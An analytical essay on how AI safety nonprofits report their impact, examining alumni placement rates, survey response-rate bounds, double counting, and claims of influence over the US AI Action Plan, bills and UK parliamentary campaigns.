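# How AI safety organizations claim credit for policy, hiring and ideas

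## What an impact claim says and how to read one

AI safety organizations, most of them non-profits, try to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some do research, some train researchers, and some press governments and companies for rules. Most depend on grants and donations, and most publish some account of what they achieved with the money. An impact claim is an organization's public statement that its work wholly or partly caused some result in the world.

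Four kinds of organization make most of these claims. Training programmes give students or mid-career professionals weeks or months of teaching and mentored research, then report where they went to work. Research institutes write papers and proposals that officials and companies may draw on, and they report publications, briefings and advisory posts. Campaign groups try to win over lawmakers and the public, and they count meetings, supporters and debates. Career advisers, of which 80,000 Hours is the best known, advise individuals on changing jobs and count how many do. Some organizations fit more than one category. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, combines legal research and consulting with fellowships and events, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

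Readers want different things from these claims. A funder deciding on next year's grant wants to know what would be lost without the grant. A recruit choosing between fellowships wants to know whether a fellowship would improve her chances of getting a job. The share of past fellows with jobs doesn't settle that, because the programme may have picked people who would have found jobs anyway. A policymaker mostly wants to know whether the people asking for a meeting understand their subject. A list of well-known employers may be enough for the policymaker but almost no help to the funder.

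### From activity to effect

The terms that evaluators of development aid use to describe results also work well for AI safety organizations. The standard definitions are in the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), which arranges results in a chain. Activities are the work itself. Outputs are the products and services the work produces, including new skills in the people it trained. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the ultimate or longer-term effects that follow from the outcomes.

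A fellowship's activity is teaching, and its outputs are the trained fellows and their papers. A fellow's job on a company's safety team is an outcome. The final effect would be a lower chance that an AI system does serious harm. A policy institute's work follows the same steps. The institute writes, holds briefings and publishes a proposal. If a government adopts the proposal, the institute hopes that companies will behave differently and that some accident will be prevented.

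An organization's control weakens at each step. The OECD notes that the team doing the work controls its outputs, but does not say the same of outcomes. It calls the conditions that must hold for one level to lead to the next "assumptions". A new official's job makes the world safer only if many assumptions are true. She needs some say over policy and has to use it well, the government has to enforce any rule she helps write, and the rule has to address a danger that actually arises.

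Nearly all impact claims stop at the outcome, for decent reasons. The final effect is a change in the probability of events that mostly have not happened and may never happen. Nobody can count the catastrophes an organization prevented, and there is no long run of similar cases to estimate how many to expect. People in the field also disagree about whether some effects are good or bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began partly as safety research, and safety researchers still dispute whether it lowered the risk or mainly helped companies sell more powerful systems. The same dispute applies to alumni who take jobs at companies building frontier models. Any figure an organization published for "risk reduced" would therefore depend as much on its own view of AI as on measurement of its work.

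The campaign group ControlAI, for example, says its purpose is to avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *2025 Impact report* lists briefings for over 200 parliamentarians, a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The briefings come near the start of the chain from activities to impact, and the coalition, debates and hearings are outcomes. Reporting only these results is fine, as long as readers notice that they don't show whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

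Evaluators use the word "impact" in different ways. *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, from the development banks' own evaluators in the Evaluation Cooperation Group, describes three uses of "impact evaluation" within the banks. Some use it for a check on whether a project met the final objectives in its planned chain of results. Others use it for a look at broad social and economic indicators that were never in that chain, or for a study that establishes whether the project caused the result. AI safety groups use "impact" even more loosely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports that in 2025 it expanded its internal capacity and its "broader impact", citing ten new staff and a cohort of 29 fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants. These are inputs and activities. Having about 190 applicants per place is good evidence of demand for the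 fellowship, but it doesn't yet show what the fellows will do.

### One official, one rule, five reports

An invented case shows how the difficulties arise even when everyone is honest. Ruth, a young lawyer, takes an online course in AI safety, spends a summer as a research fellow, and then joins a scheme that places its members in government. The scheme gets her into a ministry, where she becomes one of four officials drafting a rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents within three days. Two institutes, Alder and Birch, had each published a proposal for such a rule before she arrived.

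All five bodies could put a true sentence in their annual reports:

| Body | What it could truthfully report | What readers would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Online course | A graduate of the course now writes AI rules in government. | Ruth enrolled because she already meant to work on AI policy. |
| Summer fellowship | Alumni have gone on to jobs in national government. | Two other programmes trained or placed the same person. |
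| Placement scheme | A fellow we placed helped to draft the incident-reporting rule. | The ministry had another candidate it rated almost as highly. |
| Alder Institute | The government adopted our proposal on incident reporting. | The drafters had Birch's paper on their desks as well. |
| Birch Institute | The new rule reflects our recommendations. | Alder had published much the same idea a year earlier. |

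A reader who added up the reports would count three people in government when there is only one. The rule would also be counted three times, because Alder, Birch and the placement scheme all mention it, and the count could reach five next year if the course and the fellowship mention it too. This is double counting, which means adding up claims in which two or more organizations each take full credit for the same result. A donor who gives to only one of the five may never encounter it, but a large funder that supports all five will if it adds up its grantees' reports to judge its portfolio. The funder then needs a method for dividing the credit.

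Alder's sentence is an attribution, which presents the institute as the cause of the result, while Birch's is a claim of contribution, that its work was one of several causes. The technical meaning of "attribution" is a little weaker than the everyday one. Under the OECD glossary, evaluators can attribute a change to a project without claiming that the project was the only cause, provided they take account of the other influences. The glossary defines contribution as the part a project plays, together with others, in bringing about a result.

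Advocacy groups have good reason to describe their impact as a contribution. *Whose Impact Is It, Anyway?*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, borrows an illustration from Paul Brest, a writer on philanthropy, in which villagers are pushing a boulder uphill and a passer-by joins in. The boulder reaches the top, and nobody can tell whether the passer-by's help was needed. The Center also gives the example of a campaign by many groups for women's right to own land. If the bill passes, no single group can easily claim to have caused it, and there is no identical country without the campaign to compare with. The Center still suggests interviewing lawmakers and others involved about what each organization did and how much it mattered. For Birch, that would mean asking Ruth and her three colleagues which papers they used, and for what.

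Claiming a "contribution" can be a way to avoid explaining how an organization affected an outcome. The Welsh organization ProMo-Cymru quotes a complaint from the aid blog Aidleap that the word is "far too often used as a get-out clause" by people who want to imply credit without working out how they earned it. Anyone who claims a contribution should still explain how large it was and how it led to the result, which a phrase like "reflects our recommendations" doesn't do.

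Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. The OECD glossary defines the counterfactual as the situation that might hold if there had been no intervention, and notes that evaluators can estimate it from a control group, from a comparison group, or by constructing a hypothetical. If Ruth had not done the summer fellowship and everything else had stayed the same, she might have gone straight from the course to the placement scheme, in which case the fellowship changed nothing. She might have reached the ministry a year later, in which case its effect was one extra year of her work there. Or she might have given up, returned to commercial law and never worked at the ministry. "Our alumna works at the ministry" is true in all three cases, so it doesn't show how much impact the fellowship had. The glossary's related term,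 "additionality", explicitly covers the second case, because a result may be additional if it is larger, better or quicker than it would otherwise have been, as well as if it would not have happened at all.

Even the third story leaves open how much the fellowship changed, because the ministry would have filled the post anyway. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done a job, written a text or run a campaign just as well. If the runner-up would have drafted the same rule, the fellowship changed Ruth's career but not the rule. If the runner-up knew nothing about AI and would have let a weak draft through, the fellowship can claim much more credit. Only people inside the ministry could say which is true, and a survey of alumni won't reach them.

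Texts are replaceable too. Without Alder, the drafters would still have had Birch's proposal, so on a strict counterfactual reading Alder made no difference to the rule. The same is true of Birch. Yet if neither had written anything, the ministry might never have thought of incident reporting. Under the counterfactual test, then, neither institute can get credit for a rule that both claimed in their annual reports.

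Published claims rarely come with this much background, and often the verb is the best guide to what an organization is claiming. ControlAI says it "sparked" the two Lords debates, which is a claim to have caused them. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, makes the same kind of claim by saying that ControlAI's work "led to" those debates and the Canadian hearings. The witnesses Andrea lists at the hearings include two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Either of the other two organizations could truthfully put the hearings in its own report. ControlAI's claim could still be true, since one group may well have done the work that got the hearings started, but a reader needs to know what that work was.

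Other organizations choose more cautious verbs. GovAI (2026), a research institute that also trains people, writes that alumni of its programmes "went on to" places that included Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. This means only that the alumni went there after the programmes, though readers of an annual report may infer that the programmes helped them get there. LawAI reports that its director, Christoph Winter, acted as a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers of general AI models comply with EU law. Outsiders can check that he held the role, and LawAI does not claim there that any clause came from him. Such wording keeps an organization from overstating its case, but a funder can't learn from it how much the advice mattered.

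### Three methods and four views

Organizations claim credit in three main ways. They count alumni who work in AI companies, governments and research groups, they point to policy texts that contain their ideas, such as laws, codes and companies' own safety frameworks, and they name bills they advised on. In the invented case, the three programmes would each count Ruth among their alumni. Alder and Birch would point to the text of the rule, and an institute that had also met the drafters could list the rule among those it advised on.

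People who argue over whether such claims are good enough tend to hold one or more of four views:

- Visible results are enough. The alumni are in their jobs and the words are in the law, and a small organization that believes time is short should get on with producing more of both.
- Only the difference made counts. A placement or a clause in a bill is no evidence of impact until somebody has made a serious estimate of what would have happened without the organization.
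- Credit must be divided. Most results in this field have several causes, so the shares that organizations claim should add up to the one result that occurred.
- Detailed evaluation should be left to funders. They can see confidential data and compare grantees with one another, and a public report need only summarize the work.

Some of these views are compatible. A person can think that credit must be divided and that funders should divide it, since only they see all the reports at once. The first two views conflict, because Ruth's job at the ministry is enough to support the claim if visible results suffice, but supports it very little if only the difference the organization made counts.

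## Counting alumni in AI companies, governments and research groups

Training programmes usually report their alumni's jobs as a placement rate, the share of alumni who hold a given kind of job at a given time. The rate depends on who counts as an alumnus, what counts as AI safety work, when the programme counts, and how it treats people who never answered the survey. Ruth, the young lawyer in the invented case, is a success for her online course if it counts any job in AI policy, but not if it counts only research posts or surveyed her during the summer, when she was still a fellow somewhere else.

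### Published rates and their definitions

GovAI runs three-month fellowships on AI governance in London and Washington. Talos Network prepares people for European AI policy through a reading group, a week in Brussels and, for its top fellows, a paid placement. At LASR Labs, in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing a technical safety paper under a supervisor. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety. MATS gives researchers a mentor, a stipend and office space in Berkeley or London. It has published the fullest account of the five, so it appears twice below.

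| Programme | Rate | Work that counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 60% | A longer-term role in AI governance | One year after the fellowship |
| Talos Network | 70% (58 of 83) | A role "directly contributing" to AI policy and safety | Any time from 2022 to 2025 |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Work in AI safety or security | No date |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | An "impactful role" | Within six months |
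| MATS, 2024 | 78% of 72 respondents | A job or internship in alignment or control, or independent alignment research | Early to mid 2024 |
| MATS, 2026 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 2026 |

These rates can't be used to rank the programmes, because GovAI's definition is much stricter than LASR's. GovAI leaves out alumni in graduate school or temporary posts and those who work in AI safety outside governance. LASR counts any work in safety or security, and its examples range from the UK AI Security Institute to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Some of the 40% that GovAI leaves out would count as successes under LASR's definition. BlueDot's phrase is looser still, because it doesn't define "impactful".

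Talos describes the alumni it counts in two ways within the same fundraising appeal. In the summary, it says 58 of 83 alumni moved into roles that contribute to "advanced AI policy and safety". Further down, it says the same 58 are in roles contributing to "AI safety". The second wording claims more, because plenty of AI policy work, such as work on copyright or competition, has little to do with safety.

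Another difficulty is that Talos pays for some of the jobs. Placements last four to six months and Talos funds them, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, a host organization. Talos says a €20,000 donation pays for a six-month placement at bodies including the Centre for European Policy Studies, and it lists the same organization among the places where alumni now have roles. Alumni may well have stayed on there after the funding ended. But a placement that the programme pays for is closer to an output than an outcome, so the count would be more useful if it showed how many of the 58 held jobs that someone else was paying for. The same problem applies to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its fellows' time in government is part of the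 programme, so the number who remain in government afterwards is more informative.

Organizations' alumni counts are not always consistent. GovAI's director writes that 74 people took part in the fellowship in 2025, while the section on talent in the same annual report gives 81. The larger number fits that section's description of a plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as growth of nearly 25%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 60%, because the 2025 fellows had not yet been out for a year when GovAI published that figure. Talos calculates its percentage from 83 alumni but describes a network of over 100 professionals. In its advertisement for an earlier round, MATS limited its 80% to alumni who had graduated before 2025. When it recruited for summer 2026, it claimed "about 80% of alumni" without that limit, which extended the claim to people who had only just finished. MATS restored the limit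 for the autumn round.

Alumni counts depend on when they are taken, because new researchers often take months to find a post. In July 2024 MATS finished a four-month extension for 36 scholars who wanted to continue their projects. About five months later, it followed up and heard from 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no paid work. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. MATS published these results and called the unemployment a partial failure of its own support for leavers. Since even scholars with a mentor's endorsement and outside funding had this much difficulty, a programme that counts its alumni after five months will probably look worse than an equally good one that waits two years.

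GovAI's fixed interval is the best of the methods in the table, because every alumnus has had the same time to look for work. MATS's 2024 survey reached some people about two years after the programme and others less than a year after. Talos writes that alumni "have transitioned" and LASR that they "have gone on to work" in the field, wording that would also cover someone who spent six months at a think tank and then left for a bank. LASR gave the same 90% figure in an advertisement for an earlier round. The new cohort may have done as well as the old ones, or LASR may have kept the old number. LASR also wrote in the earlier advertisement that "many more" had continued working with their supervisors, which is hard to reconcile with a remainder of only 10%.

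### The MATS survey of 2024

For its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their work since. It received 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) or control (limiting the harm they could do if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which brings the total to the headline figure of 78%. The report is detailed enough for outsiders to check this arithmetic, but the survey is now out of date because MATS has trained several more cohorts.

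The 29% who are independent researchers may include people with a good grant and several papers as well as people between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful. Another was on a project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a training programme, so two programmes could report the same person. MATS prints the 49% next to the 78%, and the 49% is the better measure of how many alumni have employers.

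The 46% response rate matters more than either of the other figures. If the 72 people who answered are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 did not answer. Of those who answered, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work. The share for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from about 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 was doing alignment work, to about 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

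The same calculation works for any survey. If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents in the relevant work, the true share for all alumni lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, regardless of *p*. With a response rate of 46%, the range is 54 percentage points wide, and MATS would have needed answers from 73% of its alumni to halve it. For the 18 scholars who answered out of 36 after the extension, the 61% in full-time safety work becomes a range from 31% to 81%.

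Both ends of the range are very unlikely, because the 85 surely included some people who were doing alignment research and some who weren't. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing it, the overall figure would be about 57%. A gap in that direction is likely, because people whose careers went well are more willing to fill in a form about them. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) used a later alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, which it called "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and advised treating as evidence of the upper bound of its impact. However, people on busy safety teams may ignore surveys, which would have the opposite effect.

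That later survey is a poor update. It had 123 respondents, and MATS had trained roughly 450 people by then, so the response rate was about a quarter if the survey went to all of them. MATS's table lists between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organizations, but the summary below it gives 50–80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier labs, which seems unlikely.

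The 80% that MATS now advertises is the more useful comparison. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that its survey data were incomplete, that the information was usually public, and that it was researching each alumnus's employer and would share the results separately. If the 80% comes from that research, it is reassuring that it is close to the survey's 78%, because the research doesn't depend on who replies. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, because the newer one includes two more cohorts and security work, and most of the people it covers have had longer to find jobs. In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS doesn't say how many people are behind the 80% or how it found out where they work. It has said it is preparing an updated impact analysis, which could settle both points.

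### Alumni who work on capabilities

Many alumni work at companies whose main business is building more powerful AI. People in the field call that work "capabilities" research, and many of them think speeding it up leaves less time to make the systems safe. An alumnus who joins such a company may therefore reduce the danger or add to it, depending on her work there and on who is judging.

MATS deserves credit for asking whether its alumni work on capabilities. Its 2024 report originally listed five respondents (7%) as working or interning in that area, which MATS later corrected to one (1.4%). Two of the five had not completed the programme within the period the report covered, and two more had answered the survey in September 2024, after MATS had finalised the data for its statistics. Including the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS reasonably argues that this would misrepresent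 the group, since it had also left out several other alumni who answered late. Still, the published share fell by four-fifths solely because MATS changed which responses it counted. With only one to five people in the numerator, the percentage depends mostly on such choices.

The 85 non-respondents could change the share much more, because someone who left a safety programme to build more capable models has an obvious reason not to answer its survey. If one in ten of them had left to do that work, the share for all alumni would be about 6%.

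MATS also quotes descriptions of their work from the three alumni it still lists. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, gives the model much of its ability. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to boost AI safety, and some readers would have counted that person as working on safety. The alumni chose these labels themselves. MATS told the reader who had asked about companies that alumni on labs' safety teams generally chose alignment and control, and that some also ticked capabilities.

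An employer's name doesn't show whether an alumnus works on safety. Anthropic employs both people who study how models deceive and people who make models stronger, and a list of alumni employers would show "Anthropic" for both. In the follow-up to the 2024 extension, the one scholar who had joined a frontier lab was in a technical role outside safety, but would have counted as a success in a tally of alumni at leading AI companies. MATS claims that more than 200 alumni do safety or security work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and elsewhere. This claim would be easier to assess if MATS counted alumni at companies separately and gave people's teams.

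Even knowing which team an alumnus joined may not settle whether their work counts as safety. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, list the blurred line between safety and capabilities work as a topic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback sits on that line, and safety researchers still argue over it. One MATS alumnus wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, but that "it's unclear (<70%) if the sign here is positive."

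Defenders of the programmes have an argument that doesn't require classifying every alumnus's job correctly. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so a programme that sent half its alumni to each side would still raise safety's share. If a field had 2,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding 50 of each would lower the ratio from 20 to 1 to under 14 to 1. I think the arithmetic is right, but the ratio is only part of what matters.

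Someone who believes the danger depends on how soon very capable systems arrive would count the 50 extra capabilities researchers as a harm, no matter how many safety researchers came with them.

### The case for counting alumni

Jobs are among the few results in this field that are easy to check. A staff page or public profile will usually confirm that a person works where a programme says she does, whereas a claim to have influenced a minister's thinking is very hard to confirm. Programmes can also make up for a poor response rate by looking people up, which MATS could do for most of the 85 people who didn't reply. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve outreach, selection and career support, so the count helps it run the fellowship regardless of what it shows donors.

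Programmes also bring people into the field sooner. MATS writes that it has "accelerated" more than 500 researchers, which is a more modest claim than having "trained" or "placed" them, because many could have entered the field eventually without it. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, as many people in the field believe, an extra year of a good researcher's work is very valuable. A placement rate doesn't measure this well, because it records where people are but not when they got there. The time between finishing a programme and starting a first job in the field would be a better measure, and programmes that already track careers could publish it. In 2024, MATS took a similar approach when it asked alumni whether the programme had sped up their publications.

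Employers benefit from these programmes' selection as well as their training. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for its 81 places. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants after an AI screen, scoring against written criteria, and a final ranking by mentors. A small safety organization could not run a search on that scale, but when it hires an alumnus it gets someone who has passed one and then spent weeks working under supervision. Alumni also see the credential as a benefit. When MATS asked in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents chose research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor.

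Talos Network reports that it came second as a source of AI policy talent in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of safety organizations' hiring needs. Talos presents this as independent validation of its track record. The result does show that employers like its fellows, but it doesn't show whether the 70% is right, or how much of their ability the fellows gained at Talos rather than already had when it chose them.

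*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that many recent hires at places like METR, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or joining organizations that bring others into the field, because one person can recruit several researchers. It cites large surveys by Coefficient Giving's team and many conversations with people working on AI risk, which suggest that past efforts had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. Asking people already in the field avoids the problem of alumni who don't reply, but it misses those who took a course and went elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has also paid for most of Talos's budget and supports GovAI, so it is defending its own grants, though as a large funder it has seen more of the evidence than outsiders have.

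The last argument is that averages miss most of the value. After the summer 2023 programme, a MATS team member wrote that the top one to five scholars plausibly accounted for most of the impact. MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as well as Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. MATS says that 10% of those who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. If a few scholars do account for most of the impact, a cohort that produced one organization like Apollo and many people who couldn't find jobs might have done more good than a cohort in which everyone found a steady job.

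If that is right, it supports keeping track of alumni but undermines the placement rate, which gives a founder and an intern the same weight. It also calls for reports that follow a few people closely for years and describe what their organizations went on to do. Recording that someone founded a start-up isn't enough, since some start-ups will fail and others will drift into capabilities work. MATS counts only start-ups that are still active, which leaves out the failures. A funder would need to know how many failed to judge how often backing a possible founder succeeds.

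## Pointing to policy documents, bills and company frameworks

A staff page can confirm whether an alumna works at a ministry, but no public record shows where officials found the wording of a rule. An organization that claims credit for policy therefore has to show that it took part in making it, and some ways of taking part are much easier to prove than others.

The weakest claim is that a policy text resembles something the organization had already proposed. Alder and Birch, the two institutes in the invented case, could both make this claim about the incident-reporting rule. To support the claim, the proposal has to be older than the policy text and should share some detail with it that rival proposals lack. Even then, the resemblance doesn't prove that any official read the proposal.

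A citation is better evidence of that. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported in its newsletter *IFP Update* (2026) that the White House Council of Economic Advisers cited the group's research in its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. Anyone can look up the citation, but readers also need to check how the economists used the research, because officials can take a statistic from a paper and ignore its recommendations.

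Advice is harder to check, but it may matter more because an adviser can change a text before it is published. ControlAI says it was "happy to advise" on a 2026 amendment in the UK Parliament that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. To support such a claim, an organization needs someone who received the advice to confirm it and say what it changed.

Staff who draft a text or hold an official post in the drafting usually leave a public record. For example, Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working on models that pose systemic risk. The post shows that he had a say in the text, but a reader would have to compare successive drafts and talk to the other drafters to learn which passages he changed.

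Sponsoring a bill is the strongest claim of the five, because a legislator has openly shared the bill with the organization. California lets outside groups sponsor bills, and the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for developers of the most powerful models. The reader still needs to know whether a sponsored bill passed and how much of the original text survived.

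This ordering ranks claims by how well they show that an organization took part, and is a poor guide to how much difference the organization made. An organization that sponsored a bill that died in committee has changed less than one whose paragraph a civil servant copied into a regulation without credit.

### America's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In February the White House science office had asked the public what the plan should include. Just Security names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among those who replied before the 15 March deadline.

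The government received 10,068 submissions on its AI Action Plan, according to an Institute for Progress project description that The Living Library reprinted. Institute for Progress' *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) sorts over 4,700 recommendations from them. The plan has 103 recommendations, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), so the database has about 45 for each one in the plan. With so many suggestions, most of the plan was bound to resemble somebody's submission, whether or not an official had read it.

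In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, posted in July 2025 soon after the plan's release, IAPS staff wrote that the plan "incorporates" several of the institute's priorities and listed six. IAPS claimed less in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), where it wrote that it "contributed to" the plan and that provisions on location verification and research priorities reflected its recommendations. The year-end summary omits the other four priorities, which are data centre security, tests of frontier models for national security risks, responses to AI incidents, and AI for cyber defence.

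Location verification means checking which country an exported chip is in, for example by timing how long it takes to answer a signal from a known place. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted in March, asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to work with industry on hardware features that help enforce export controls. It also asked for a feasibility study of location checks based on signal delay, and a trial registry of chips at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls. The White House plan, archived in full as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells the Commerce Department and two White House offices to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" with industry. The plan shares the idea and the term with IAPS's submission, but it doesn't include the feasibility study, the signal-delay method or the registry.

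The Institute for Progress (2025) made a request similar to IAPS's in its own submission, proposing that firms in smuggling hotspots be allowed to buy more chips if the chips had features such as geolocation. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that two legislators who welcomed the White House's recommendation had already introduced bills to require location verification after sale. One of them, Representative Bill Foster, said the recommendation "aligns closely" with his Chip Security Act.

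The White House may therefore have taken the idea from the bill. That wouldn't disprove IAPS's claim, because IAPS says the bill incorporates its research, and its influence could have reached the White House through Congress. But the year-end review would then count the same influence twice, once for the plan and once for the bill. The idea also has more than one source. A footnote in IAPS's submission cites a CNAS report from January 2024, three months before IAPS's own paper on the subject. Onni Aarne co-wrote both.

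The claim about research priorities is weaker. The White House recommends a programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control, and robustness against inputs designed to fool a model. It also wants these subjects to have priority in the next national AI research plan. IAPS had asked for the same plan to include a list of critical security technologies, but its own table of priorities covers hardware security, the behaviour of AI agents, the cybersecurity of models, evaluation, and how models learn and reason. Only the last comes close to interpretability. Elsewhere, IAPS mentions "explainability" and "adversarial resilience" as subjects for new centres at the national laboratories.

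Two other submissions fit this passage better. The Institute for Progress wanted a large interpretability programme that defence agencies could coordinate. *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed a national initiative on explainability, with DARPA building on a programme it ran from 2017 to 2021. Both groups compared their proposal to the Human Genome Project.

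In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists writes that the plan's proposals on scientific datasets and on using AI to discover materials "echo" its own, and that a planned procurement toolbox "closely mirrors" one of its earlier recommendations. The toolbox is the best match. The Federation had asked the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to build a digital platform to help agencies acquire AI, and the White House assigned the toolbox to the same agency. The contents differ somewhat, since the Federation wanted guidelines and good practice that put safety and fairness first, while the White House wants agencies to be able to choose easily among several models.

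Other groups made similar claims about the same passages. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, warmly welcomed the plan. Its author connects many passages to his own submission or his colleagues' work. The table covers six passages and counts any group that linked a passage to its own earlier work, even if the group did not claim to have caused the passage.

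| Passage in the plan | Groups that linked it to their own work | Did the Institute for Progress ask for something similar in March? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification for chips | IAPS, FAI | Yes |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | IAPS, Federation of American Scientists | Yes |
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | IAPS, Federation of American Scientists, FAI | Yes |
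| Scientific datasets for AI | Federation of American Scientists, FAI | No |
| Support for Focused Research Organizations | Federation of American Scientists, FAI | No |
| Procurement toolbox | Federation of American Scientists | No |

Five of the six passages have at least two claimants, even though this count covers the published reactions of only three groups out of thousands of submissions. Many more organizations could probably make similar claims.

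The Federation first published in 2020 on Focused Research Organizations, which each take on one well-defined scientific problem that is too big for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. It writes that these organizations have since raised over $100 million from philanthropists, and it believes the US government has now explicitly embraced the model for the first time. It doesn't say that the drafters got the idea from its work, but five years of publications on an unusual proposal with a distinctive name are better evidence of influence than one general paragraph in a submission.

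A shared name can also be misleading. IAPS asked for an "AI Center of Excellence" to evaluate models, and the Federation wanted one to help state and local governments buy and use AI. The White House used "AI Centers of Excellence" to mean places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. Someone who assigned credit by matching phrases would credit both groups with a proposal neither had made.

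The published reactions are also selective. IAPS made more than 30 recommendations in March, and several prominent ones are missing from the plan, including export controls on Nvidia's H20 chips, rewards for people who report smuggling, and the designation of AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The Federation made 22, and the plan contains nothing like its visa for founders of AI companies or its drive to train 100,000 more teachers a year. The Federation did criticize the plan at length, over limits on state regulation and the removal of climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, but neither group published a list of its own recommendations that didn't make it into the plan. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether an organization succeeded more often than a large batch of sensible proposals would by luck.

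Including a policy in a plan also doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and deadlines. A year later, according to the Wilson Center, most of the 103 recommendations had seen some progress, but the government was still working on delivery in areas such as energy, procurement and exports. The plan only directed agencies to explore location verification, which they can do without ever requiring it.

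### Bills in Congress and amendments in Parliament

In its review of 2025, IAPS writes that it "helped advance real legislative impact". It says two bills incorporate its work: the Chip Security Act, which drew on its research on location verification, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which drew on its proposal for a BIS whistleblower programme. Under that proposal, BIS would use penalties from violators to reward people who report illegal exports.

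Neither bill had become law when IAPS published the review. TimesLIVE reported in July 2025 that both the bills and the administration's plan left the technology and cost of location verification undecided. Most bills in Congress never pass, so "legislative impact" is a generous description of bills at that stage. The narrower claim that two bills before Congress contain ideas IAPS had promoted would be easier to defend.

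Another group could also claim credit for the whistleblower proposal. IAPS dated its submission 14 March 2025. The Institute for Progress dated its own 15 March, and proposed a reward fund for people who tip off BIS, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The submissions are too close together for one group to have taken the idea from the other's, so it must already have been in circulation. IAPS may still have persuaded the bill's authors, but only they or their staff could confirm that.

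ControlAI has taken a more public route. It began contacting every UK lawmaker in late 2024, and it asks those it briefs to support its campaign to have superintelligence recognized as a threat to national security. About half do, according to ControlAI (2026). The coalition grew from about 110 in ControlAI's impact report to more than 125 by July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

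This is one of the better policy claims in the field, because the named supporters can confirm or deny it. Under a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of both Houses of Parliament have signed up, which is still a lot for a new campaign with fewer than 15 staff. Recruitment has slowed from about 110 supporters in a little over a year to perhaps 15 in the next six months, though ControlAI had said it would turn to concrete policy change in 2026.

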